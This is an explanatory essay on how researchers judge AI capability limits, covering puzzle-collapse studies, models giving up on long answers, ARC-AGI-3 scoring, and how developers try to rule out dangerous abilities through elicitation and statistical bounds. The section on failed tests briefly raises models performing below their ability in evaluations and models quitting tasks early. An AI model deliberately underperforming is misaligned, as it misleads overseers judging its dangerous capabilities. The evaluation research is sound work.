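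Another reason Shojaee and colleagues suspected a limit is that the models still collapsed at about the same puzzle size when the prompt gave them the solution method to follow. But a single limit on the number of moves would not easily explain their results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, yet failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. The researchers suspect that the model had seen fewer examples of River Crossing in training.

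### Long answers, impossible puzzles and programs

Lawsen, who credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, pointed out that some models explain why they stop. One noted that the pattern continued but said it would stop "to avoid making this too long". An automatic checker scores this as a failure to solve the puzzle, but on Harding and Sharadin's account the model was not attempting the full list, so the answer should not count.

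He also found that some of the River Crossing puzzles have no solution, because six or more pairs can never get across in a boat that holds three people. The models had received zeros for failing to solve them.

Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. Their answers were highly accurate and used under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics. He concluded that the models understood the method and had trouble only with listing tens of thousands of moves.

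He acknowledges a gap in his argument from length. Most models collapsed before nine disks, even though the list of moves for nine disks takes only about 5,000 tokens. He therefore suggests that models misjudge how much they can write and stop too soon. This would still be a limit, but on their ability to judge their own capacity rather than their ability to solve puzzles.

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible River Crossing puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They answered the argument about length by checking where the first wrong move came. With eight disks it came around move 40 of 255, and with ten disks usually within the first 100 of 1,023. A model that makes a wrong move that early has not run out of space. This is a good answer for attempts that contained a wrong move, but it doesn't apply to models that declined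 to write the list.

They rejected the test with programs because the standard solution is probably in the training data, so a model could reproduce it without understanding it. They compare this to a student who uses software in an exam on integration. The comparison is fair if the question is whether a model can carry out a long procedure unaided. But a model that can write the program has the method in some form, so its difficulty is probably in following the method for hundreds of moves.

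Asking for a few moves at a time avoids the problem of long answers. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, giving Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the current position each time. The model still failed consistently with about eight disks or more. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports that no answer in its Tower of Hanoi tests reached the 30,000-token limit, so running out of space was not the main problem there either.

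By contrast, when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable River Crossing puzzles, Gemini reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four, in up to 200 moves. It did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. An observer who had seen only the original scores would have put the model's limit far too low.

### Giving up compared with trying and failing

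In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often models give up. They gave six models Tower of Hanoi puzzles with 2 to 12 disks, and used other language models to check the working for remarks that the answer would be too long to write out. They counted a failure as giving up if the working included such a remark, and as trying and failing if it didn't.

| Model | Share of failures that were giving up | Average accuracy |
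|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.3% | 64% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% | 66% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 61% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash gave up least and was also the least accurate, so a model's willingness to keep going is a poor predictor of how well it will do. Similarly, the table's figures imply that Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave up on roughly 23% of all the puzzles and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on only 3%, but Sonnet 4.5 solved just four percentage points more. It seems to have attempted many puzzles that Sonnet 3.7 would have abandoned, and got most of them wrong.

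Some of the giving up was reasonable. Igbinedion and colleagues estimate that Claude models use about 25 tokens per move, so solving 12 disks would take around 102,000 tokens, well over their 64,000-token limit. The labels are also rough. When people judged a sample of 50 answers, the automatic method wrongly flagged 21% of those they considered free of such remarks and missed 20% of those that had them.

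The researchers then removed the suspected obstacle, as Firestone recommends. They trained a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, on correct worked solutions that contained no remarks about length. On seven-disk puzzles, the share of answers with such remarks fell from 63% to 34%, but accuracy rose only from 3.3% to 6.7%, which is one more puzzle out of 30. On five-disk puzzles, accuracy rose from 77% to 83%. Giving up had hidden a little of this model's ability, but the model could not solve most of the larger puzzles anyway.

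### How small errors produce a collapse

A sudden collapse need not mean that a model has stopped reasoning. Suppose it gets each move right 99% of the time, whatever the size of the puzzle. Its chance of getting every move right is then

5 disks: 0.99³¹ ≈ 73%

8 disks: 0.99²⁵⁵ ≈ 8%

10 disks: 0.99¹⁰²³ ≈ 0.003%

The model is equally reliable in all three cases, but its score falls from respectable to almost zero.

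*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tests this idea by keeping the puzzle at ten disks and asking for only the first c moves. The disks had shuffled labels so that the models could not reproduce a memorised solution. Accuracy collapsed as c grew, following the curve that accumulating small random errors would produce. A constant error rate can't fully explain the failures, though, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with ten in Apple's tests.

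If the errors are small and random, checking each move should remove most of them. A system must make fewer than about one error in 1.5 million moves to have an even chance of completing a 20-disk puzzle. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed the puzzle's roughly one million moves without a mistake. The system requested each move separately and collected answers until one led the others by a set number of votes.

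Voting works less well on Checker Jumping. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave models the best strategy and asked for one move at a time. The models made almost no errors on most moves, but on a few positions a model was wrong more than half the time. More votes do not help there, because the most popular answer is wrong. Different models had trouble with different positions, which suggests that these positions are not hard in themselves.

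Pushkin and Abbé had the model plan eight moves ahead whenever its answers disagreed, and combined the plans from neighbouring positions. With this method, GPT-5.2 solved 80% of puzzles with 17 checkers of each colour, which take 323 moves. In Apple's tests, models' accuracy had already collapsed at four checkers of each colour, which take 24 moves.

These results are consistent with Apple's, which came from earlier models that had to write everything in one go. Here, people supplied the strategy, divided up the task and designed the voting, so the results show what a model can do as part of such a system.

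Newer models still fail on large puzzles when they work unaided. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle at increasing levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro answered correctly about 80% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro over 70%, but both failed at some of the higher levels. Models that did well on one puzzle did not reliably do well on others. GPT-5 Pro passed every level of a logic puzzle up to the sixth, yet failed the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi, which Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 passed. Later models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 series, may do better.

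### Needless reasoning and needless steps

Models also keep working after they have found the answer. On Apple's easiest puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often found the right solution early and then explored wrong ones. With one to four disks, the solutions it considered tended to get worse as it continued. Chen, Xu and colleagues had noticed similar behaviour in *Do Not Think That Much for 2+3=?* (2024), where reasoning models used about 20 times as many tokens as ordinary ones to add two and three.

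Agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing waste steps too. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar et al., 2025) compared their steps with routes that people worked out by hand, and found that even the best agents took at least 1.4 times as many steps as necessary.

Lengthy reasoning about an easy sum is poor evidence that a model finds the sum hard. If its developers rewarded correct answers in training regardless of length, extra tokens did not reduce its reward, just as losing points did not reduce AlphaGo's reward if it still won the game. Checking an answer also helps on difficult problems, and a model that always checks will sometimes do so needlessly. The extra work does suggest that the model is bad at judging when it has done enough, which is a narrower limit than being bad at arithmetic.

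Needless effort is better evidence of a limit when it uses up something the task requires. On the hardest puzzles in Apple's study, Claude often settled on a wrong solution early and never recovered, using up the remaining tokens required to find the right one.

*Circular Reasoning* (2026) gives an odder example. A model had to move 18 disks so that the number of moves each disk made followed the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on, where each number is the sum of the two before it). The model began sensibly, then repeated the same suggestion about the total number of moves. The first 18 Fibonacci numbers add up to only 6,764, but moving 18 disks takes at least 2¹⁸ − 1 = 262,143 moves, so the puzzle has no solution. The model had already written down the formula for the minimum and could have ended the search by adding up the sequence, so it does seem to have missed a shortcut.

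Some wasted steps come from how people set up the task. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had two copies of Gemini take turns at the Tower of Hanoi. The pair began to struggle with only four disks, a puzzle that can be solved in 15 moves, and often moved disks back and forth indefinitely without breaking a rule. A single copy did better when it worked through the puzzle a few moves at a time. An observer who saw only the pair would underestimate what the model could do alone.

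### Efficiency as part of the definition of intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills, given the knowledge it starts with and the experience it gets. Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and become equally good at a new game, but one needs ten practice games and the other ten million. By this definition, the first is more intelligent, and the second's inefficiency is direct evidence of a limit, without any further argument about hidden abilities.

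The definition concerns how efficiently a system learns, so it penalises needing a lot of practice but not necessarily using a lot of electricity. It also separates intelligence from skill. A program that has played millions of games of Go may beat every professional and still have learned inefficiently.

Chollet and the ARC Prize organisation built a series of tests on this idea. The third, ARC-AGI-3, consists of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then reach it. People who had never seen the games could solve all of them, but the best AI models scored below 1% in March 2026.

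The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with people. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, the score for each completed level is

(actions in the human baseline ÷ actions the system took)²

with a maximum of 1.15. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, because the weight of each level is its number. Suppose a game has three levels, and a system matches people on the first, takes twice as many actions on the second and never finishes the third. Its score for the game is

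(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0) ÷ (1 + 2 + 3) = 25%.

ARC Prize has changed the human baseline since the launch. The Decoder, a news site, reported that the baseline was originally the second-best of ten first-time players. It is now the upper median, which would be the sixth-best of ten. If the second-best player took 20 actions and the sixth-best took 30, a system that took 40 would have scored 25% under the old rule and would score 56% under the new one. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* mentions luck as one problem found before the update. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could rule out the shortest route.

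Because of the squaring, systems with very different abilities can get similarly low scores. A system that completed every level with 15 times as many actions as people would score about 0.4%, and so might a system that completed hardly any levels. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* suggests that these models misunderstood the games. They often noticed what an action did without working out the general rule behind it, or mistook the game for another from their training data.

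### Whether waste falls as ability rises

GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, scored far higher. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% and 99.9% under two setups. The change in the baseline can explain little of this improvement. Even doubling every baseline would only have quadrupled the score of a system far behind people, taking GPT-5.5 from 0.43% to 1.7%.

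In the standard setup, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other setup also preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize ran both with different settings for how much the model reasons:

| Reasoning setting | Standard setup | Setup that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
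| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

When its reasoning carried over, Astra at the maximum setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has worked out how a game operates, it usually needs about as few actions as people do, though it had expected people to keep using fewer even after AI systems could solve the games. So in these games, a large number of extra actions is fairly good evidence that a model has not understood the rules.

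It is hard to judge waste from one part of a task, because long reasoning before a single move can look like overthinking and still make the whole task cheaper. In the standard setup, the full test cost about half as much with Astra at the maximum reasoning setting as with no reasoning. Better reasoning probably saved moves later, and every move uses tokens. However, Astra scored higher with no reasoning than with a little.

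The setup also had a large effect on waste. Across the games that Astra solved in both setups, it used 49% fewer tokens when its reasoning carried over. In the standard setup, where its reasoning didn't carry over, it presumably had to work some things out again. Much of the extra effort therefore came from a constraint on the model, which an uninformed observer could easily have mistaken for a lack of intelligence.

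The evidence does not show that more capable models generally waste less. Astra needed far fewer actions than would be expected from its predecessors' scores, but in Apple's tests the reasoning models used more tokens on easy puzzles than ordinary models did, despite doing better on harder ones. A new skill can remove one kind of waste while adding another, and the two examples measure different things.

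### Why cost and ability are separate

ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions that affect the game, not reasoning or tool use. An agent that ran a thousand simulations of a level before each move would get the same score as if it had seen the answer at once. In a separate test with access to code, Astra did something similar, writing its own tools for each game, such as models of the game's state and programs that searched for good moves.

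Astra therefore looks efficient or wasteful depending on what the observer counts. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. They attempted about nine games per session, so each attempt cost about $13, or $18 with the bonus. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, enough to pay people for over 1,000 attempts. The energy a person's brain uses on one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity.

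Astra solved the games, so they were within its capability. It may have used too much computation, but that would only show that it was inefficient. Similarly, Stiller's 262-move chess win is still a win, even though finding it took a huge search. Heavy computation doesn't even count directly against a system's intelligence under Chollet's definition, which is about how efficiently a system learns from experience.

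Cost limits what a system can do on a fixed budget. On a $100 budget, Astra might complete fewer of these games than a person would. That would be a real limit under those conditions, but a cheaper model or a larger budget could remove it.

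## Showing that an AI model lacks a dangerous ability

A developer that underestimates a model's ability to help someone build a biological weapon may release it without the safeguards that would have prevented it from giving that help. Developers regularly have to judge what a model can do, because their safety policies tie precautions to its abilities. In *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a researcher at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, explains that companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI justify releasing a model partly by citing upper bounds on its risk.

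The developer first names an ability that would call for stronger safeguards, such as giving a novice substantial help with a weapon. It then picks tasks that a model with this ability should be able to do. If the model being tested fails them, the developer concludes that it lacks the ability and releases it with ordinary safeguards.

Some developers test for dangerous abilities in two stages. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' safety policies, quotes one that starts with preliminary tests. The developer runs in-depth tests, with serious elicitation, only if the preliminary ones "cannot rule out" a hazardous skill. So if a model has the skill but fails the preliminary tests for lack of a good prompt, it never gets the in-depth tests that would have revealed the skill.

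### What a failed test assumes

A success sets a floor on what a model can do, but a failure shows that the model lacks the dangerous ability only under four assumptions:

1. The tasks represent the ability.
2. The testers' elicitation was thorough.
3. Users will not have better tools, or make more attempts, than the testers did.
4. The model was trying.

The test tasks are often harmless substitutes for dangerous ones. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, explain that laws and treaties restrict research on biological weapons, so testers often use similar but harmless procedures, such as growing low-risk bacteria. A model that fails at the harmless version will probably fail at the dangerous one if both need the same skills, but nobody can check this without trying the dangerous one. Testing a model alone can also hide a risk, because the model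 may fail by getting stuck at a step that anyone using it could do themselves.

Testers also have to guess what users will try. The two-stage policy lists prompting, further training and tools as elicitation methods, but it got only half marks on this point because it does not show that these methods would match the efforts of the people it is meant to guard against. The problem is worst when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone can then retrain it and the developer can no longer monitor or stop them. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that developers should therefore do elicitation testing on such models before release.

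A model may also perform below its ability in a test, and on Harding and Sharadin's account, failing at a task it didn't attempt is no evidence that it lacks the ability.

### What 100 failures can rule out

Suppose all four assumptions hold and a model fails a task 100 times in a row. If its chance of success on each attempt is p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. That equals 5% when

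p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 2.95%.

If a model fails all 100 attempts at a task, testers can say with 95% confidence that its true success rate is below about 3%, because a higher rate would produce 100 straight failures less than 5% of the time. For n straight failures, the bound is roughly 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. It takes about 300 straight failures to bring the bound down to 1%, and about 3,000 for 0.1%.

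A success rate below 3% may sound like inability, but small chances add up over many attempts. These are the chances of at least one success:

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

If a model succeeds at a task 1% of the time, testers who make 100 attempts have a 37% chance of seeing only failures. A user who then makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success.

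A 1% success rate is more worrying in hacking than in biology, because repeated attempts help a user only if failures have minor consequences and successes are easy to recognise. Someone trying to break into a computer often learns within minutes whether an attempt worked, while someone following faulty laboratory instructions might lose weeks and never find out which step was wrong.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, and attempts at the same task often are not. METR runs each model six times on every task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose a model fails six times at each of 17 tasks, or 102 times in all. If the six runs at a task always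 turn out the same way, the testers have seen only 17 independent failures. The upper bound on the share of such tasks that the model can do is then 1 − 0.05^(1/17), or about 16%.

Ruling out rare events takes far more testing. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, note that showing a difference in how often self-driving cars have severe crashes takes hundreds of millions of miles. The rule of three gives a similar figure. If human drivers have about one fatal crash every 100 million miles, a self-driving fleet needs to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash before its maker can say with 95% confidence that it does no worse. The claim covers only the kinds of road and weather in which the fleet drove.

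### How much elicitation can add

Repeating trials does not make up for poor elicitation, because every trial has the same handicap. *Frontier Lag* cites Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI models, which observed that models that fail without tools or worked examples often succeed with better elicitation. It also cites 2024 work by METR in which changing the elicitation made much more difference on certain tasks than changing the model version.

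Changing the setup around a model can greatly improve its performance. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did far better on the ARC-AGI-3 games when its reasoning carried over between requests. The trained model was the same in both cases, so a tester with only the standard setup would have greatly underestimated what it could do. Bengio and colleagues say that some outsiders used scaffolding, software that gives a model tools and manages its work, to bring out greater hacking ability in some models than tests before release had measured.

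Further training can also bring out ability that a model already has. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), training without human-labelled answers matched or beat training with them on a range of tasks. Since nobody supplied the right answers, much of the improvement presumably came from what the models already knew. The paper also cites work by Yue and colleagues in which models without this kind of further training solved at least as many problems as the trained versions when given enough attempts. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time usually looks incapable on a single attempt, but it has a 99.4% chance of solving the problem at least once in 100 attempts.

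Elicitation sometimes uncovers little extra ability, as when Igbinedion and colleagues trained a model on worked solutions to the Tower of Hanoi. This kind of result makes a limit more believable, though it is evidence only about the kind of training they tried.

After enough training, it is hard to tell whether the training brought out an ability the model already had or taught it a new one. For a safety decision, it is more useful to know how much effort the training takes. If a model becomes dangerous after training on 100 examples from the internet, many people could make it dangerous. Few could do so if the training requires thousands of solutions written by specialists, and those few might not need the model.

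*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* concludes that developers should publish a model's measured capability as a lower bound and state how they elicited it. It also recommends giving outside testers the resources for elicitation that the developer cannot do. But it grants that uncertainty about what else the model can do is the best argument for restricting access, since a developer that cannot tell how much others will get the model to do has good reason to limit who can use it.

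Better elicitation methods would help attackers as well as testers. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls for more reliable ways to elicit harmful abilities and for efficient ways to infer rare ones that are hard to elicit in a laboratory. It also warns that methods for making a system more dangerous, rather than just testing it, could be sensitive to share.

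### When developers could not rule an ability out

A model's performance depends heavily on the exact questions and prompts. Bengio and colleagues therefore consider it difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do a particular dangerous task. In 2025, three leading developers faced this problem with biological and chemical weapons:

- OpenAI turned on stronger safeguards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5's reasoning model as a precaution, without definitive evidence that they had reached the level that calls for them.
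- Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not exclude the possibility that further testing would show the model had crossed the company's threshold.
- Google DeepMind added protections after Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off an early-warning alert.

This caution makes sense if underestimating a model's abilities does much more harm than overestimating them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that unnecessary safeguards do 1 unit of harm and that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards does 100. If the safeguards would work, they are worth adding whenever the chance that the model has the dangerous ability is above 1%, so they would still be worth adding if tests left a 5% chance.

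Studies that find no effect need the same care. In an uplift study, researchers compare how well people do a task with an AI model and without one, for example with only the internet. According to Bengio and colleagues, early uplift studies on biological weapons found little or no effect, and any effect was generally not statistically significant. These studies were small, their participants may not have been typical, and they soon went out of date. In a later study, models without safeguards gave people substantial help on stand-in tasks. The early models may have been less useful, but small studies could easily have missed a moderate effect.

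### When the tests became too easy

Even a tester with perfect elicitation needs tasks that the model fails, and in 2026 METR began to run out of them. METR measures the length of task that a model can do. It estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve to the model's results. In simplified form, the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

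Here h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If a model passes nearly every task, METR cannot tell at what length its success rate drops, so a horizon of 50 hours may fit the results almost as well as one of 15.

METR had tried to prevent this by enlarging its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raising the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). This gave much tighter estimates for recent models. Then Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at over 80% of the tasks. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval extended to 60. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the larger collection as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models were close to the top score.

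In March, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives the model's time horizon as at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. If a model passed four of those five, the 95% interval for its true success rate on such tasks would run from about 28% to over 99%, so METR could not tell whether the model's horizon was above or below 16 hours. On 8 May 2026, METR added a notice to its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

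The interval for Mythos runs from about half the estimate to more than three times the estimate, so the lower limit on its ability is less uncertain than the upper limit. But both limits depend on how METR analyses the results. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), leaving out the publicly available tasks reduces the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 40%. Correcting for errors in the human task times might reduce the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction between 0% and 60%.

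Anthropic had a similar problem with its own tests. The tests had shown that earlier models were below its next safety level, but Opus 4.6 reached the top of their scale. The company relied instead on a survey of 16 of its researchers, who said the model could not fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The researchers may well have known more about the model's weaknesses than any fixed test could show, but outsiders could understandably distrust a company's survey of its own employees.

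Harder tasks would let evaluators set upper limits on models' abilities again for a while. The METR researcher estimates that having two people do each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. If progress continues at its current rate, the researcher expects that by mid-2027 no test from 2026 or earlier can rule out dangerous abilities in leading models.

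### Safety margins and trends

If a model is weak enough, a tester can show that it lacks a dangerous ability without perfect elicitation. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tested 15 models on 16,108 questions. Babbage-002, an early OpenAI model, got 10% right, compared with 84% for OpenAI's o1. Some of Babbage-002's failures probably came from poor elicitation, because it often repeated the question instead of answering it. But a better prompt would be very unlikely to make it a competent virologist.

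A developer can make this reasoning more precise with a safety margin. Suppose a dangerous project would take an expert 160 hours, and better elicitation could at most quadruple a model's time horizon. The table uses METR's curve with β set to 0.8, which roughly fits the figures Bengio and colleagues give for the best systems of 2025. Those systems succeeded half the time on software tasks of just over two hours and 80% of the time on tasks of 25 minutes.

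| Measured horizon | Chance of completing the project in one attempt | Chance with better elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| 8 hours | 8% | 22% |

These percentages are rough, because they apply the curve to tasks far longer than the model's horizon. But they suggest that the margin has to be very large, since the model would still complete a project 20 times as long as its horizon about once in 12 attempts.

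Trends across models can be used to estimate abilities beyond the range of direct tests. In *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, Donahue (2026) related the overall capability scores of 14 reasoning models to their METR time horizons and predicted a horizon of about 16 hours for Mythos. METR later published a result of at least 16 hours. The match is impressive, but METR could not measure much beyond 16 hours, so it would have been hard to show that the prediction was too low.

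Using a past trend to set an upper limit on a model's abilities is risky because progress can speed up. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher revisits software engineering forecasts from 14 January 2026, which already seemed much too conservative a month later. A developer that sets a limit this way should therefore allow for the model being well above the trend.

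### Estimating ability from the pattern of results

A total score doesn't show which tasks a model failed or why. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, compare this to the high jump. We can predict that an athlete who can clear two metres will fail at three, but we can't predict much from an 85% success rate unless we know how high the bar was.

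*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for inferring an agent's abilities from tasks that need several at once. Suppose an agent has to find a reward hidden behind a wall. It must understand that the reward still exists, remember where it went, and find a way there. If the agent fails, any of these abilities could be missing. But if it does well on other tasks that need memory and navigation, the most likely explanation is that it does not understand that hidden objects still exist.

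The researchers express this as a statistical model and use Bayes' rule to infer each agent's abilities from its results. For a simple search task, the model is roughly

P(success) = σ(navigation ability − distance) × σ(visual ability − difficulty of seeing the reward)

where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. The two parts multiply because good eyesight is no help to an agent that cannot move. If an agent's navigation ability exceeds the demand by 3 and its visual ability falls short by 3, its chance of success is about 0.95 × 0.05, or 5%. The full model also includes random errors and any preference for turning left or right.

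Burden and colleagues applied the method to 68 agents from a competition with 69 such tasks. They withheld a fifth of the tasks and used the method to predict the agents' results on them. For agents that succeeded between 20% and 70% of the time, its predictions were better than those based on each agent's average score.

To test how accurately abilities can be inferred from behaviour, one team invented 30 artificial agents with known strengths and weaknesses, and another team tried to identify these from the agents' results. The second team described about 75% of the agents correctly. It was very good at finding a single weakness in an otherwise able agent, but it missed agents that appeared to understand hidden objects but were using a shortcut, such as going to the last place where they saw the reward.

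The method also underestimated one agent, which understood hidden objects only in tasks with cups. The second team's model did not include the type of each task. From the agent's failures in the other hidden-object tasks, which all had platforms, it inferred that the agent lacked this understanding and also had trouble with platforms. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error in estimating this ability was 0.28 across all the agents, but 0.13 for those built only from features that the model included. The method can separate only the causes of failure that its designers thought of, so it still relies on the assumption that the tasks represent the ability.

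Zhou and colleagues adapted the idea to language models. They wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of social science, and had a language model rate how much of each a question requires, from 0 to 5 or more. They defined a model's ability on each scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its ability on the second scale is too low, even though it easily meets the other demands.

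They then trained a program to predict from these demands which questions each model would get right. The table gives the chance that the program rated a randomly chosen success as more likely than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 0.50. The table also gives the average gap between the predicted and actual success rates.

| Questions to predict | Chance of ranking a success above a failure | Average gap |
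|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 percentage point |
| Tasks left out of the training | 0.81 | 2 percentage points |
| Whole benchmarks left out of the training | 0.75 | 4 percentage points |

The method predicts performance on new tasks almost as well as on familiar ones, but it is less accurate on new benchmarks. Microsoft's summary of the work, *ADeLe*, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. That figure may be the ranking measure rather than accuracy, since GPT-4o scored 0.88 on that measure for familiar tasks and 0.85 for new ones.

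A model can also succeed at questions above its ability level, since a level of 4 means only that it gets half the level-4 questions right. For example, if its success rate were 50% at level 4, 12% at level 5 and 1.8% at level 6 (invented figures), it would still have an 84% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts at a level-6 question. A developer worried about a single success should therefore look at the model's success rate on the hardest questions, although tests usually have the fewest of these.

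The method is also weakest there for the best models. On new benchmarks, the ranking measure fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for reasoning models, compared with at most 0.06 for the others. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a lack of extremely difficult questions, since the best models' success rates stayed well above zero even at level 5. They expect predictions to improve as researchers add questions that these models usually fail.
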